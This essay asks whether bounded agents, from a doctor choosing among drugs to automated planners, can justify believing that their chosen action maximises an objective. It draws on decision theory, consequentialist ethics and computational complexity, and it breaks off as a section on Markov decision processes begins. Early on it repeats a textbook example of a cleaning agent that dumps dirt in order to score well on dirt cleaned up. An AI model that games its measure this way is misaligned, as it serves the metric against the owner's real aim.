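# Can bounded agents justify believing that their chosen action maximises a specified objective?

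## What is being claimed when an action is said to maximise an objective?

An action maximises an objective if nothing else the decision-maker could have done would score higher on a stated measure. Claims of this kind, explicit or implied, are common. A route planner offers the fastest way to the airport, a utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that does the most good, and engineers build programs that pick the move with the highest expected score. These decision-makers all have limited time, information, memory and computing power, and have usually examined only a small part of what they could have done. Whether they, or someone speaking for them, can justify believing the claim matters in ethics, decision theory and the design of automated systems. The answer depends on what "maximises" means, since the word has at least six possible meanings and some make the claim far easier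 to defend than others.

### Objectives and consequences

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, and a bounded agent is one with the limits just described. An objective is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome and so ranks the outcomes from worst to best. For the route planner, the number might be minutes saved. For the classic utilitarian, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, it is the total good for everyone minus the total bad for everyone. An optimality claim is the claim that no available alternative scores higher on the objective than the chosen action.

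An action can maximise an objective and still be unwelcome, because the objective may not capture what people want. In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) give the example of a cleaning agent whose owner measures success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up, which scores very well on that measure even though what the owner wanted was a clean floor.

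The actual value of an action is the score of the outcome it would in fact produce if the agent performed it. An agent performs only one of its available actions, so only that one has any consequences. Hajek points out in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* that this action then trivially has the best consequences, and also the worst. For the claim that it maximises an objective to have any content, we must compare what it led to with what the other actions would have led to, and nobody can observe what those actions would have led to.

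The comparison is harder still when consequences are diffuse (spread in small portions over many people) or delayed (arriving long after the act). Most acts have consequences of both kinds. Suppose someone walks to the shop for soap. She intends only to bring home soap, but she also holds up a driver at the crossing for a few seconds. The driver reaches the next junction behind a lorry instead of ahead of it, and a dozen people begin their evenings slightly later. Small shifts in timing like these can matter a great deal. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, from which the errand comes, remarks that Hitler would almost certainly never have existed if, even months before the conception, his father had run to buy soap instead of walking. An objective that covers everyone's welfare for all time includes all of these effects.

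Since nobody can see that far, agents fall back on probabilities. The expected value of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is given the action:

EV(a) = Pr(O₁ | a) × V(O₁) + Pr(O₂ | a) × V(O₂) + … + Pr(Oₙ | a) × V(Oₙ)

Here a is the action, the Os are its possible outcomes, V is the score that the objective assigns to an outcome, and Pr(O | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the action. Philosophers often write "utility" for "value". The term "expected value" is slightly misleading, because the expected value may not be a possible result. For example, a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 50, but nobody who takes it should expect to receive 50.

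### A doctor and three drugs

An action can maximise expected value even when it is certain not to maximise actual value. The standard illustration is a case from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, quotes it in full and notes that Regan had published a similar example in 1980. A doctor, Jill, must choose one of three drugs for her patient, John. One is safe but imperfect. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

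Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, puts numbers on a version of the case. The numbers are arbitrary, but they make its structure easy to see. A complete cure scores +100, death −100, a cure with uncomfortable side effects +75, and leaving John untreated −50. Feldman's safe drug is B, and the gambles are A and C. (In Jackson's own version the safe drug is A.)

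| Action | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Prescribe B | +75 | +75 | +75 |
| Prescribe C | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Prescribe nothing | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Each possibility has a probability of one half. The expected value of A is therefore (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0, and the expected value of C is the same. B leads to +75 in either case, so it has the highest expected value of the four. But whichever drug is the cure scores 100, which is 25 more than B. Jill can therefore be certain, before she writes the prescription, that B is not in fact the best action.

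Maximising expected value is also different from choosing the option most likely to be best. A and C each have a 50% chance of being best, and B has no chance, but A has a lower expected value than B because the loss would be so large if A were the wrong drug. If p is Jill's probability that A is the cure, A's expected value is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which exceeds B's 75 only when p is above 0.875.

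Suppose she prescribes B, and a better-informed colleague then tells her that A was the cure. She may well say that she should have prescribed A. Spelman discusses such a case and observes that this later judgement seems just as true as the earlier one in favour of the safe drug. The two judgements need not conflict if the earlier one concerned expected value given what she knew and the later one concerned actual value. The same distinction applies to bad luck. Russell and Norvig describe a pedestrian who crosses a street just as a door falls from an aircraft overhead. Crossing was still rational, since most such crossings succeed and the pedestrian could not have foreseen the door.

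An agent's probabilities depend partly on its prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Suppose Jill runs a test that identifies the right drug nine times in ten, and the test points to A. If her prior for A was 0.5, her probability rises to 0.9 and A's expected value becomes 80, which is higher than B's. A colleague who began with a prior of 0.3 and reads the same result arrives at about 0.79. For him, A's expected value is about 59, which is lower than B's, so he should stay with B. Both doctors are careful and have the same objective and test result, but they disagree about which action maximises expected value because they began with different priors. The calculation doesn't determine which prior they should start from.

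A policy is a rule that settles what an agent does in every situation it may meet, such as "prescribe B whenever A and C look alike". Regret is how much more the best policy in some comparison class would have scored than the agent did, so a regret figure means little unless the comparison class is known. Suppose there are ten patients like John, and A turns out to be the cure for nine and C for one. A doctor who gives all ten B scores 750. Giving them all A would have scored 900 − 100 = 800, so her regret against policies that always prescribe the same drug is 50. Her regret is 250 against a rule that picks the right drug for each patient, which would have scored 1,000. If the cures had split five and five, always giving A or always giving C would have scored zero, so B would have been the best fixed prescription and her regret against fixed prescriptions would have been zero.

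### Six claims in order of strength

Someone who says that an action maximises an objective might mean any of the following, listed roughly from most to least demanding.

1. Best in fact: no available alternative would have had a higher actual value. This is false of drug B, and Jill knows it.
2. Best in expectation on the evidence: no available alternative has a higher expected value, using the probabilities that the available evidence supports. This is true of B.
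3. Best according to the agent's own model: the comparison is again one of expected value, but with the agent's own probabilities and scores, however it came by them. This is true of B if Jill's beliefs match her evidence.
4. Near-optimal: the action falls short of the best alternative by no more than a stated distance. This is true of B even for actual value, if the stated distance is 25.
5. Better than the alternatives considered: the action beats the other options that the agent compared. This is true of B among the four on Jill's list.
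6. Chosen by the best program available: the action comes from a program that does at least as well as any other the same machine could run in the same environments. This settles nothing about B taken alone.

The claims are ordered by how much the claimant has to get right about the world, but each claim need not imply the next. For example, whichever of A and C is the cure is best in fact but far from best in expectation.

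Few people would claim that their choice in a significant decision was "best in fact". *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes a passage in which Jackson gives a further reason to set this standard aside. He argues that a guide to action has to be present in some way to the agent's mind, and the agent may be unable to see which action has the best results. Expected value seems to be something an agent can work out, although Feldman argues that outside simple examples this is even harder than working out actual value.

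An agent's evidence and the agent's own model can differ, which is easy to miss. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* describes a similar distinction by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that an act can be wrong relative to the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs. In one of its examples, an adult notices that a sweet is labelled "poisonous to infants" but fails to draw the conclusion and lets a baby eat it. He acts well according to his own model but badly given his evidence. The essay finds difficulties both in using several senses of "wrong", as Parfit does, and in using a single sense relative to whatever is "given". Someone who claims that an action maximises an objective can avoid that dispute by stating which probabilities they used in the calculation.

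Evidence can even determine which action is best without helping the agent find it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The listener is already confident of simpler facts that logically entail the answer, 181 and 457. Giving that answer is therefore the best action on the listener's evidence, but hardly anyone would find it in time.

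Agents also overlook options. Suppose someone walks along the highway because the nicer route through the park never occurs to her. She might have carefully compared both sides of the highway and picked the better one. She could then correctly claim to have chosen the best option she considered, even though she would have preferred the park.

An agent can be certain that its choice is nearly optimal and still think it is probably not the best. If an agent has 1,000 options, knows only that each has a value between 99 and 100, and picks one at random, it can be certain that its choice is within one point of the best. But leaving exact ties aside, the chance that it has picked the best option is one in a thousand. Even if research lets it find an option that is fifty times as likely to be the best as a random pick, that chance is only 5%. The agent should then be 95% confident that some alternative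 is better than its choice, and certain that it is better by no more than a point. That difference is probably negligible if a point represents a pound, but not if it represents a thousand lives.

### Reasons and track records

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether anyone has good grounds for believing it. Feldman illustrates this with two doctors, each choosing between two treatments. The first looks up the possible outcomes but keeps getting the sums wrong because he has drunk too much, so he hands over the first bottle he finds in a drawer of free samples. By luck, it is the treatment with the higher expected value. The second looks everything up and checks his calculations twice, but a burst of solar radiation makes his calculator display the wrong answer. He prescribes the treatment with the lower expected value, and the patient recovers completely. Feldman uses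 these cases to argue against the idea that agents are blameless exactly when they maximise expected utility. The cases also show that neither a correct choice nor a good outcome amounts to a justification.

The careful doctor can justify his choice by listing the treatments, their possible outcomes, the scores and the probabilities, and showing how the sum comes out. This is one kind of justification, and it does not require the agent to have done the sum before acting. On Jackson's view, as Heydari Fard explains it, a doctor who prescribes the safer drug without stopping to think can still be justified, because she already holds the beliefs that support the choice.

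The other kind is a reliable track record, meaning the method that produced the choice has done well in similar cases. The agent may have no reasons to offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the criterion that makes a choice good from the procedure for making it. In its example, the criterion of a good stock investment is its total return, but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about habits. People brush their teeth in the morning without calculating, and the habit can reliably maximise expected utility with almost no mental effort. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each possible next note would probably ruin the performance.

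Reasons for believing that an action maximises an objective are only as good as the outcomes and numbers they rely on, and even the drunk doctor could have produced calculations. A track record supports the belief only if someone has scored the earlier outcomes and the new case resembles the old ones. Both conditions are easy to meet for a headache remedy, but there may be no scored outcomes for a decision whose main effects arrive in forty years.

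### The system's claim and the developer's claim

Suppose Jill consults a program, and it displays the message that drug B maximises expected health for John. This is a claim about one action for one patient, and one would assess it by looking at John's file, the list of drugs and the program's model of how they work. The company that built the program may want to claim instead that it recommends well across the patients hospitals will use it for, which is a claim about a policy. Assessing that claim would require looking at many cases and knowing which patients it covers, how the company scored the results and what it compared the program with.

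Neither claim implies the other. A program that picked the drug with the highest expected value in 990 of 1,000 test cases may still be wrong about John, and a program that does badly on most patients may be right about him. The test record supports roughly 99% confidence in the single recommendation, but only if John resembles the test patients and nothing in his file suggests that his case is one of the difficult ones. If his combination of illnesses never came up in testing, Jill can infer very little from that figure.

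The record also does not show that the program is the best available, since a rival program might have got 995 cases right on the same machine. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, observes that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so for a given class of environments some program, or small group of equivalent programs, must do better than all the rest. He calls this standard "bounded optimality". Such a program exists, but a developer who claims to have built it needs grounds for ranking it above every other program the machine could have run.

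## Is the claim easier to justify for expected value than for actual value?

Feldman argues that, in real decisions, it is even harder to work out which act maximises expected value than which act is in fact best. He is responding to a common defence of utilitarianism. Critics have long complained that the theory is impractical, because people usually cannot tell which act will have the best actual outcome. Many utilitarians reply that people should maximise expected value instead. Jill, for example, cannot find out which drug is the perfect cure, but she can see that the safe drug has the highest expected value, so this rule seems to give her something to act on. If Feldman is right, the claim that an act maximises expected value needs more support than the claim that it has the best actual outcome.

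### What each claim requires

Feldman's main example of the reply comes from a textbook by the philosopher Mark Timmons, who suggests that people can calculate expected utility in many cases. Timmons imagines a charity event that the organisers can hold indoors or outdoors. Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, an outdoor event is worth 2,000 in dry weather and −80 in rain, and an indoor event is worth 400 whatever the weather. An outdoor event then has an expected value of (0.2 × 2,000) + (0.8 × −80) = 336, which is less than 400, so the organisers should hold the event indoors.

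In most real decisions, calculating expected value takes more information than calculating actual value. To calculate which act is actually best, a person needs a list of the available acts, the total consequences of each until the end of time, and the value of those consequences. To calculate expected value, she needs the same list of acts, every possible outcome of each, the value of each outcome, and its probability given the act and her evidence. She then has to multiply each value by its probability and add the results for each act. This means considering thousands or perhaps infinitely many possible futures for each act instead of one. Feldman calls the first task "daunting" and the second "double-daunting".

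A claim with more requirements isn't necessarily harder to justify, though, and claims about actual and expected value are hard to justify for different reasons. Jill could think for a year without learning which drug will cure John, because her evidence doesn't contain that information. But a reasoner with unlimited time and skill could work out the probabilities from her evidence, since Feldman treats the probability of an outcome as an objective fact about how that evidence bears on it. The difficulty with expected value is therefore the enormous amount of reasoning required, and Feldman's argument depends on showing that no real person could complete it.

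### Nine steps to a prescription

The principle that the right act maximises expected utility is not a procedure, since a procedure consists of steps that someone can take. Feldman therefore writes out the steps that he thinks its defenders must have in mind. In outline they are:

1. List the alternatives.
2. List every possible outcome of the first alternative.
3. Write down the value of each outcome.
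4. Write down how probable each outcome is, given that alternative and the evidence.
5. Multiply each value by its probability.
6. Add up the products.
7. Do the same for all the other alternatives.
8. Find the highest total.
9. Perform an act that has it.

Feldman then imagines Jill as a real doctor trying to follow the steps. She has trouble at step 1 because she has far more than four alternatives. Feldman checked a website and found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States. Jill could prescribe any of them, in large or small doses, or in combination. There are about 288 million possible pairs and 2.3 trillion possible sets of three, before she considers doses, over-the-counter medicines or prayers she could recite.

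Suppose she is allowed to list only the few hundred most salient options. At step 2 she needs the possible outcomes of the first option. Feldman defines an outcome as a total way the world might be if she prescribed that option, and for all she knows, thousands of these are possible. He lets her consider only the salient outcomes too, but doubts that she would know which ones are salient.

In step 3, Jill must assign a value to each outcome. Feldman describes one outcome in which the patient takes an aspirin, loses the bottle, switches to another painkiller and wakes up feeling much better. He and his wife then conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler and sends millions of people to concentration camps. One of the prisoners would have become even worse than Hitler if he had remained free. Jill cannot say how good this outcome is according to the correct theory of value, especially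 since philosophers disagree about which theory that is. Nor is there a number for how good she thinks it would be, because she has never thought about it. Feldman also doubts that her evidence supports a value for every outcome, and sees no reason to think that she could find such a value if it did.

The probabilities at step 4 raise the same difficulty. Jill has the evidence in some sense, but she cannot say how strongly it supports each of a thousand histories, and she has no opinion about most of them.

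Even if she had all these numbers, she would still have to do the arithmetic in steps 5 and 6. Feldman lists a dozen sample pairs, such as a value of 96.7 with a probability of 0.108, and supposes that about a thousand more follow. He expects the patient to be "dead and buried" before she finishes. If each product took her ten seconds, a thousand outcomes would take nearly three hours. Step 7 would then require the same work for every other alternative. A million alternatives would take more than three hundred years, so she would never reach steps 8 and 9, which are easy.

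Feldman (2012), in *True and Useful*, later made step 1 less demanding by allowing an agent to consider alternatives in groups. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a million need not consider each number if her evidence gives her no reason to expect more from one than from another. Jill could likewise put thousands of drugs under the heading "no known effect on this disease" and reject them together, which makes the number of drugs much less of an obstacle. Her claim to have found the best drug still depends on the heading being accurate, since one effective drug filed there by mistake could overturn it.

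### Do rough estimates support the claim?

Defenders of expected value know that people rarely calculate it. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart admitted that people often cannot assign numerical probabilities to events, but he saw no reason why they could not use approximate estimates in ethics, as they do in their own affairs, even if they sometimes had to toss a penny. Feldman replies that a defender of actual value can say the same. If rough methods and guesses are good enough for finding the act with the highest expected value, they should be good enough for finding the act with the highest actual value, so there was no need to replace actual value with expected value in the theory.

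Feldman is right that anyone who accepts guesses cannot claim that only expected value is practical. But a guess about expected value and a guess about actual value can lead to different prescriptions. In Smith's *Subjective Rightness* (2010), a doctor called Sue can leave her patient untreated (a value of −500), give him drug X, which will partially cure him (+100), or give him drug Y. She thinks there is an 80% chance that Y will cure him completely (+1,000) and a 20% chance that it will kill him (−25,000). If she guesses which drug is actually best, she should guess Y, because it is four times as likely as X to be the best. But Y's expected value is (0.8 × 1,000) + (0.2 × −25,000) = −4,200, far below X's +100, and Smith concludes that she should prescribe X.

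Sue does not need precise numbers to reach this conclusion. If q is the probability that Y kills the patient, Y's expected value is 1,000(1 − q) − 25,000q, or 1,000 − 26,000q. That is lower than X's 100 whenever q is above about 3.5%. A doctor who can say only that the risk is between 10% and 30% can be confident that X has the higher expected value. She would need much better information if she thought the risk was between 2% and 5%, because that range includes the threshold. In his later discussion of Jill, Feldman says that the safe drug "probably" maximises expected utility, even though he has deliberately left her without exact numbers.

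Elizabeth Harman, commenting on Feldman's original paper, suggested that people might be good at intuiting which option has the highest expected utility. Feldman replied that perhaps some mathematical savants can do this, but he certainly cannot. The disagreement matters less when one option is better by a wide margin, because Sue can then see that X is better without any special talent. When the margin is narrow, someone relying on intuition would need evidence that it is reliable. This evidence is hard to get, because Sue can observe whether a patient recovered but not whether her prescription had the highest expected value.

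The claim about actual value is sometimes easy to justify. Graham (2019), in a review of *Making Morality Work*, imagines an agent who knows only that pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50% chance of making no difference. Pressing the button cannot turn out worse than doing nothing, so if those are her only two options, she can be certain that pressing it maximises actual value. She would be just as certain without knowing the probabilities.

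### Blameless without being right

Timmons gives expected value a more modest role, suggesting that someone who maximises expected utility may do the wrong thing but does not deserve blame for it. Feldman rejects the principle that people are blameless exactly when they maximise expected utility on their evidence. In his examples, the principle would excuse a drunk doctor who maximised it by luck, but not a careful doctor who failed to because of a faulty calculator.

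The principle could be revised to ask whether the agent believed that his action maximised expected utility. This clears the careful doctor, who believed that about his treatment. Feldman then describes a young man with a strict religious upbringing who asks his rabbi about a minor matter of observance and follows the advice. He has never heard of expected utility and has no belief about what maximises it, so the revised principle wrongly exposes him to blame. Another man knows he is bad at these calculations, carelessly considers a few dozen options and chooses one despite several wise advisers telling him it is too risky. The results are horrible, but the revised principle excuses him because he believed that he was maximising expected utility.

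Behaving responsibly therefore does not justify the claim that one's act is optimal. The young man deserves no blame, but he has no grounds for saying that his act maximises anything.

Feldman's advice to people who want to avoid blame varies with the circumstances. They might consult an expert if one is available, or follow conventional morality or their conscience. If they must choose quickly, know very little, have no expert to ask, and the possible outcomes probably differ only slightly, they might as well flip a coin. He recommends calculating expected utilities in some unusual cases, such as a medical decision with few treatments, published success rates and several days to spare. There, a doctor could defend the claim that she had maximised expected utility, at least for the effects covered by the published figures. A patient could also rely on the testimony of someone who had done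 the calculation. Feldman adds that a sufficiently wise adviser could equally well tell people what maximises actual utility, so testimony doesn't make the claim easier to justify for expected value than for actual value.

### A standard for acts and a method for choosing them

Another reply defends the original theory without appealing to expected value. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that critics who call the theory impractical overlook the difference between a criterion of rightness and a procedure for choosing acts. An act can be right because it has the best consequences even if nobody could have used that fact to choose it. Feldman believes that Bales answered the objection. Peter Railton drew a similar distinction in 1984. Smith explains that such distinctions also help with a separate complaint, that utilitarians would have to calculate constantly and would lose touch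 with the pursuits and relationships that make life worthwhile. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes views like Railton's as "indirect utilitarianism".

This defends the theory well, but it does little to help someone who claims to have satisfied it. For example, a doctor who says her prescription was right because it maximised the good still needs evidence that it did.

*Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012) credits Feldman with the insight that any plausible moral theory, maximising or not, will have a version of the gap between standard and method, because an agent may not know the features on which the theory depends. Smith gives the examples of someone who accepts a rule against killing the innocent but may be mistaken about who is innocent, and a juror who may be mistaken about whether a defendant committed the crime. A claim to have maximised is still unusually vulnerable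 to this problem, since it compares the chosen act with every alternative. By contrast, a person can often know that what she said was true without considering anything else she might have said.

Smith accepts that maximising expected value is often the right principle for an uncertain agent, but denies that it can guide every agent. On her view, a principle for guiding decisions has to work with the information, time and ability that people have when they must decide. Someone who has to decide today can't use a conclusion that would take another month of study to reach. Many agents lack the probabilities they would need to calculate expected value, or the time to do the calculation.

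Smith therefore proposes a ranked list of decision guides in her 2018 book *Making Morality Work*, as Graham describes it. The first repeats the moral theory's own standard. The next tells the agent to maximise expected value as the theory measures it, and the last permits every option. An agent follows the highest guide she can use. If she isn't sure how to rank the guides, she turns to a further set of rules for ranking them, and if necessary to another set for ranking those.

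Graham doubts that this will help many people, because he expects uncertainty to grow as the questions become more abstract. He prefers to say that an unusable theory may be perfectly correct and that the deficiency lies in the people who cannot use it. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, goes further and argues that no moral theory is universally usable, even by agents who know all the facts about what is right and wrong. Either way, an agent who falls back on one of the lower guides has a reason for acting as she did and can say that she used the best guide available to her, but she no longer has grounds for saying that her act maximises expected value.

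### Savage's small worlds

Timmons's charity event example is manageable because the organisers consider only whether it will rain and ignore everything else that might happen. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) developed the theory of expected utility that many economists and statisticians now use. He intended it for simplified problems of this kind, which he called "small worlds".

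The central result of expected utility theory does not by itself justify the optimality claim. Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as though maximising expected utility, for some set of probabilities and some way of scoring outcomes. But those scores need not match the objective the agent has in mind. A program that always prescribes the cheapest drug may be perfectly consistent, and we can describe it as maximising savings, but that does not show that it maximises health. Smith likewise argues that the values implicit in a person's choices may differ from the moral value she is trying to promote, and that she would have to do a good deal of work to discover those implicit values.

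Consistency does not guarantee accurate probabilities either. Binmore imagines a gambler who feels lucky and bets on roulette as though certain numbers were more likely to come up. If her bets are consistent with one another, she satisfies Savage's conditions just as well as someone who uses the true odds.

Savage explained the limits of his approach with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require people to plan for everything in advance. Savage remarks that planning even a picnic that way is "utterly beyond our power", in a passage quoted by Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping, and a large world as one in which some bridges cannot be crossed until they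 are reached. Binmore reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to use the theory outside small worlds.

This is a substantial reply to Feldman, who insists that an outcome is a complete history of the world. Jill could instead work with four coarse outcomes, which are a complete cure, a cure with side effects, continued illness and death. She can then finish the nine steps in a few minutes. But each coarse outcome stands for an enormous number of detailed histories, and its score should be their average:

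V(C | a) = Pr(O₁ | C, a) × V(O₁) + … + Pr(Oₙ | C, a) × V(Oₙ)

Here C is a coarse outcome such as "complete cure", a is the prescription, and the Os are the detailed histories in which C happens. If the objective is John's health over the next year, the histories in which he is completely cured all score about the same, so Jill can use one number for them. If the objective is everyone's welfare for all time, their scores may differ enormously, and computing the average again requires the task that Feldman thinks is impossible.

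Jill doesn't need the exact average to rank the drugs. If the effects she ignores have the same expected value whichever drug she prescribes, they cancel out. Even if they differ, drug B scores 75 and the next-best drugs score 0, so B still maximises expected value unless the ignored effects favour a rival by more than 75 points in expectation. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the problem of whether she could ever have grounds for believing that they don't. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which may fail. Jill's argument is only as good as her reasons for thinking that the world of four outcomes resembles the real one in the respects that matter.

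### The nine steps on a machine

Much of Jill's difficulty comes from being slow. The billion products that would take her more than three hundred years would take an ordinary laptop about a second. Suppose the hospital gives the job to a program:

| Step | What faster arithmetic removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List alternatives | The labour of generating drugs, doses and many of their combinations | Treatments missing from the database |
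| 2. List outcomes | The labour of simulating many outcomes | Outcomes that the model cannot represent |
| 3. Assign values | The labour of applying a scoring formula | Choosing the formula and finding the facts it requires |
| 4. Assign probabilities | The labour of deriving them from a model | Evidence that the model is accurate |
| 5 and 6. Multiply and add | Nearly all of the difficulty | Errors in the numbers from steps 3 and 4 |
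| 7. Repeat | The delay, if the list is short enough | Lists too long even for a machine |
| 8. Find the highest total | Nearly all of the difficulty | Totals that differ by less than the likely error |
| 9. Act | Nothing | Giving the patient the drug |

The program also avoids some of Feldman's objections to steps 3 and 4. Jill has no opinion about the value or probability of most outcomes, whereas a program with a scoring formula and a statistical model can calculate both for any outcome it can represent. It can also average over rival models. The philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies proposed that agents who don't know the true chances should weight each hypothesis about them by how much they believe it. A doctor who is 60% confident that a drug cures 90% of patients, and 40% confident that it cures 50%, would put the chance of a cure at (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74. Feldman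 objects that doing this for every possible chance would take infinitely many calculations. He compares telling people to do it because they have the materials to telling them to carve Michelangelo's David because they can find a chisel and some marble. A computer can easily do the calculations for a finite list of hypotheses.

A program can therefore justify the claim that its choice is best according to its own model much more easily than Jill could. To justify the claim that the choice is best on the evidence, it would also have to show that the evidence supports its probabilities. Printing a probability of 0.032 does not show this, and multiplying faster does not make the figure more accurate. Binmore denies that extra computing power turns a large world into a small one. He says that experts might have done better before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 if they had tried harder, but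 that nobody would argue that Isaac Newton should have explored the possibility that velocities close to the speed of light do not simply add up.

How much the program still has to do depends heavily on the scope of the objective. Binmore observes that a game is a small world almost by definition. In noughts and crosses, a laptop can list every move and every continuation, and score each result as a win, a draw or a loss. If the opponent picks moves at random, the probabilities are also known, so the program can complete all nine steps and prove that its move has the highest expected score. If the opponent is instead a seven-year-old and the objective is for her to enjoy the afternoon, the moves are the same, but the rules no longer supply the values or the probabilities.

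With good trial data, a hospital might be able to justify the claim that its program chooses the antibiotic most likely to cure a patient within a month. But each prescription may also make resistant bacteria slightly more common and so harm people who fall ill years later. To justify the claim that the program maximises everyone's welfare, the hospital would also need probabilities and values for those harms, which the one-month cure rates don't provide.

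## How much computation does it take to find the best action and show that it is best?

A fast machine can quickly do the arithmetic in Feldman's nine steps, but some lists of alternatives are too long for any machine to get through. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, isolates this problem by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly and correctly reports the value of any outcome the agent asks about. The agent then only has to find the option with the highest value, without predicting or evaluating outcomes itself.

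If the agent must choose one action from a list of n, finding the best action and showing that it is best takes n questions. The agent cannot stop early, because the last action on the list might be the best. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the length of the list, so a computer could easily handle even the 24,000 drugs that Jill might prescribe. The problem becomes difficult when the agent can combine actions.

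### Twenty measures against flu

Suppose a city's health department can adopt any combination of 20 measures against a flu epidemic. Vaccinating children at school would help, and so would closing the schools, but closing them makes it harder to vaccinate the children there. The department therefore can't score each measure separately and add up the results. It has to ask the oracle about whole combinations, and n measures have 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is more than a million for 20 measures. If the order also matters, for example because it would be better to vaccinate before closing the schools, there are many more plans to compare. Four measures allow 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans: 4 with one measure, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four.

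| Measures available | Adopt one | Adopt one or two | Adopt any combination | Adopt any combination in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 40 | 40 | 820 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 2.2 × 10⁴⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, the department could check every combination of its 20 measures in about a millisecond, but checking every ordered plan would take about 210 years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more measures if order doesn't matter, and only two more if it does.

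These figures assume that the department knows nothing about how the measures interact. Any combination it has not asked about might then be the best, so no method can avoid the full search. If the department knew that the benefits add up, it could ask about each measure once, using 20 questions, and adopt all those with a positive score. The computation needed to justify a claim of optimality therefore depends on what the agent already knows about the structure of the problem, as well as on the number of options.

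### Four kinds of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check within such a limit, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly, even with unlimited time and memory.

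The hardest problems in a class are "complete" for that class, and a problem at least as hard as everything in NP is "NP-hard". Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (the limit that defines P), but nobody has proved it. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, notes that nobody has even proved that P and PSPACE are different. Most of the results below therefore rest on widely held conjectures. The count of questions to the oracle does not depend on them, because an unexamined combination could have any score.

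### Finding a plan and finding the shortest one

Classical planning, the simplest kind of planning that computer scientists study, has no chance events or hidden information. The planner has the facts that are true at the start, a goal, and a set of operators. Each operator requires certain facts to be true and then changes others. For example, a hospital robot's operator "hand over the medicine" might require the robot to be on the ward and holding the medicine, and result in the patient having it.

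Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. This is partly because the shortest plan can be very long. A hundred true-or-false facts allow about 10³⁰ states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. A program can still search for such a plan without much memory. To check whether 1,024 steps are enough to get from one state to another, it tries a halfway state and checks whether 512 steps are enough for each half, splitting each half in the same way until it reaches single steps. It needs to store only about ten halfway states at once, but it may have to try an enormous number of them.

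Restricting the operators sometimes makes it easy to find a plan but leaves it hard to find an optimal one. Bylander gives the example of the blocks world, in which a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. The robot can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most 20 moves with ten blocks. But other researchers had shown that finding the plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard. In a still simpler case, where each operator requires one fact to be true and makes one other fact true, a program can quickly find a plan if there is one. Deciding whether there is a plan with at most k steps is still NP-complete, because one step may contribute to several goals and it is hard to choose the smallest set of steps that covers them all.

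A robot that has rearranged the blocks can therefore easily show that it has done what its owner asked. Showing that it used the fewest possible moves may take far more computation than rearranging the blocks did.

Researchers have not settled the exact difficulty of every restricted case. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study operators with one precondition, which requires a fact to be true or false, and one effect, which makes a fact true or false. Deciding whether a plan exists with these operators is NP-hard, but no one has established whether the problem is in NP. They have looked for evidence by running a logic solver on small instances.

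### Chance and hidden information

Real agents also face chance, which researchers usually represent with a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent chooses an action in its current state, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with known probabilities. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

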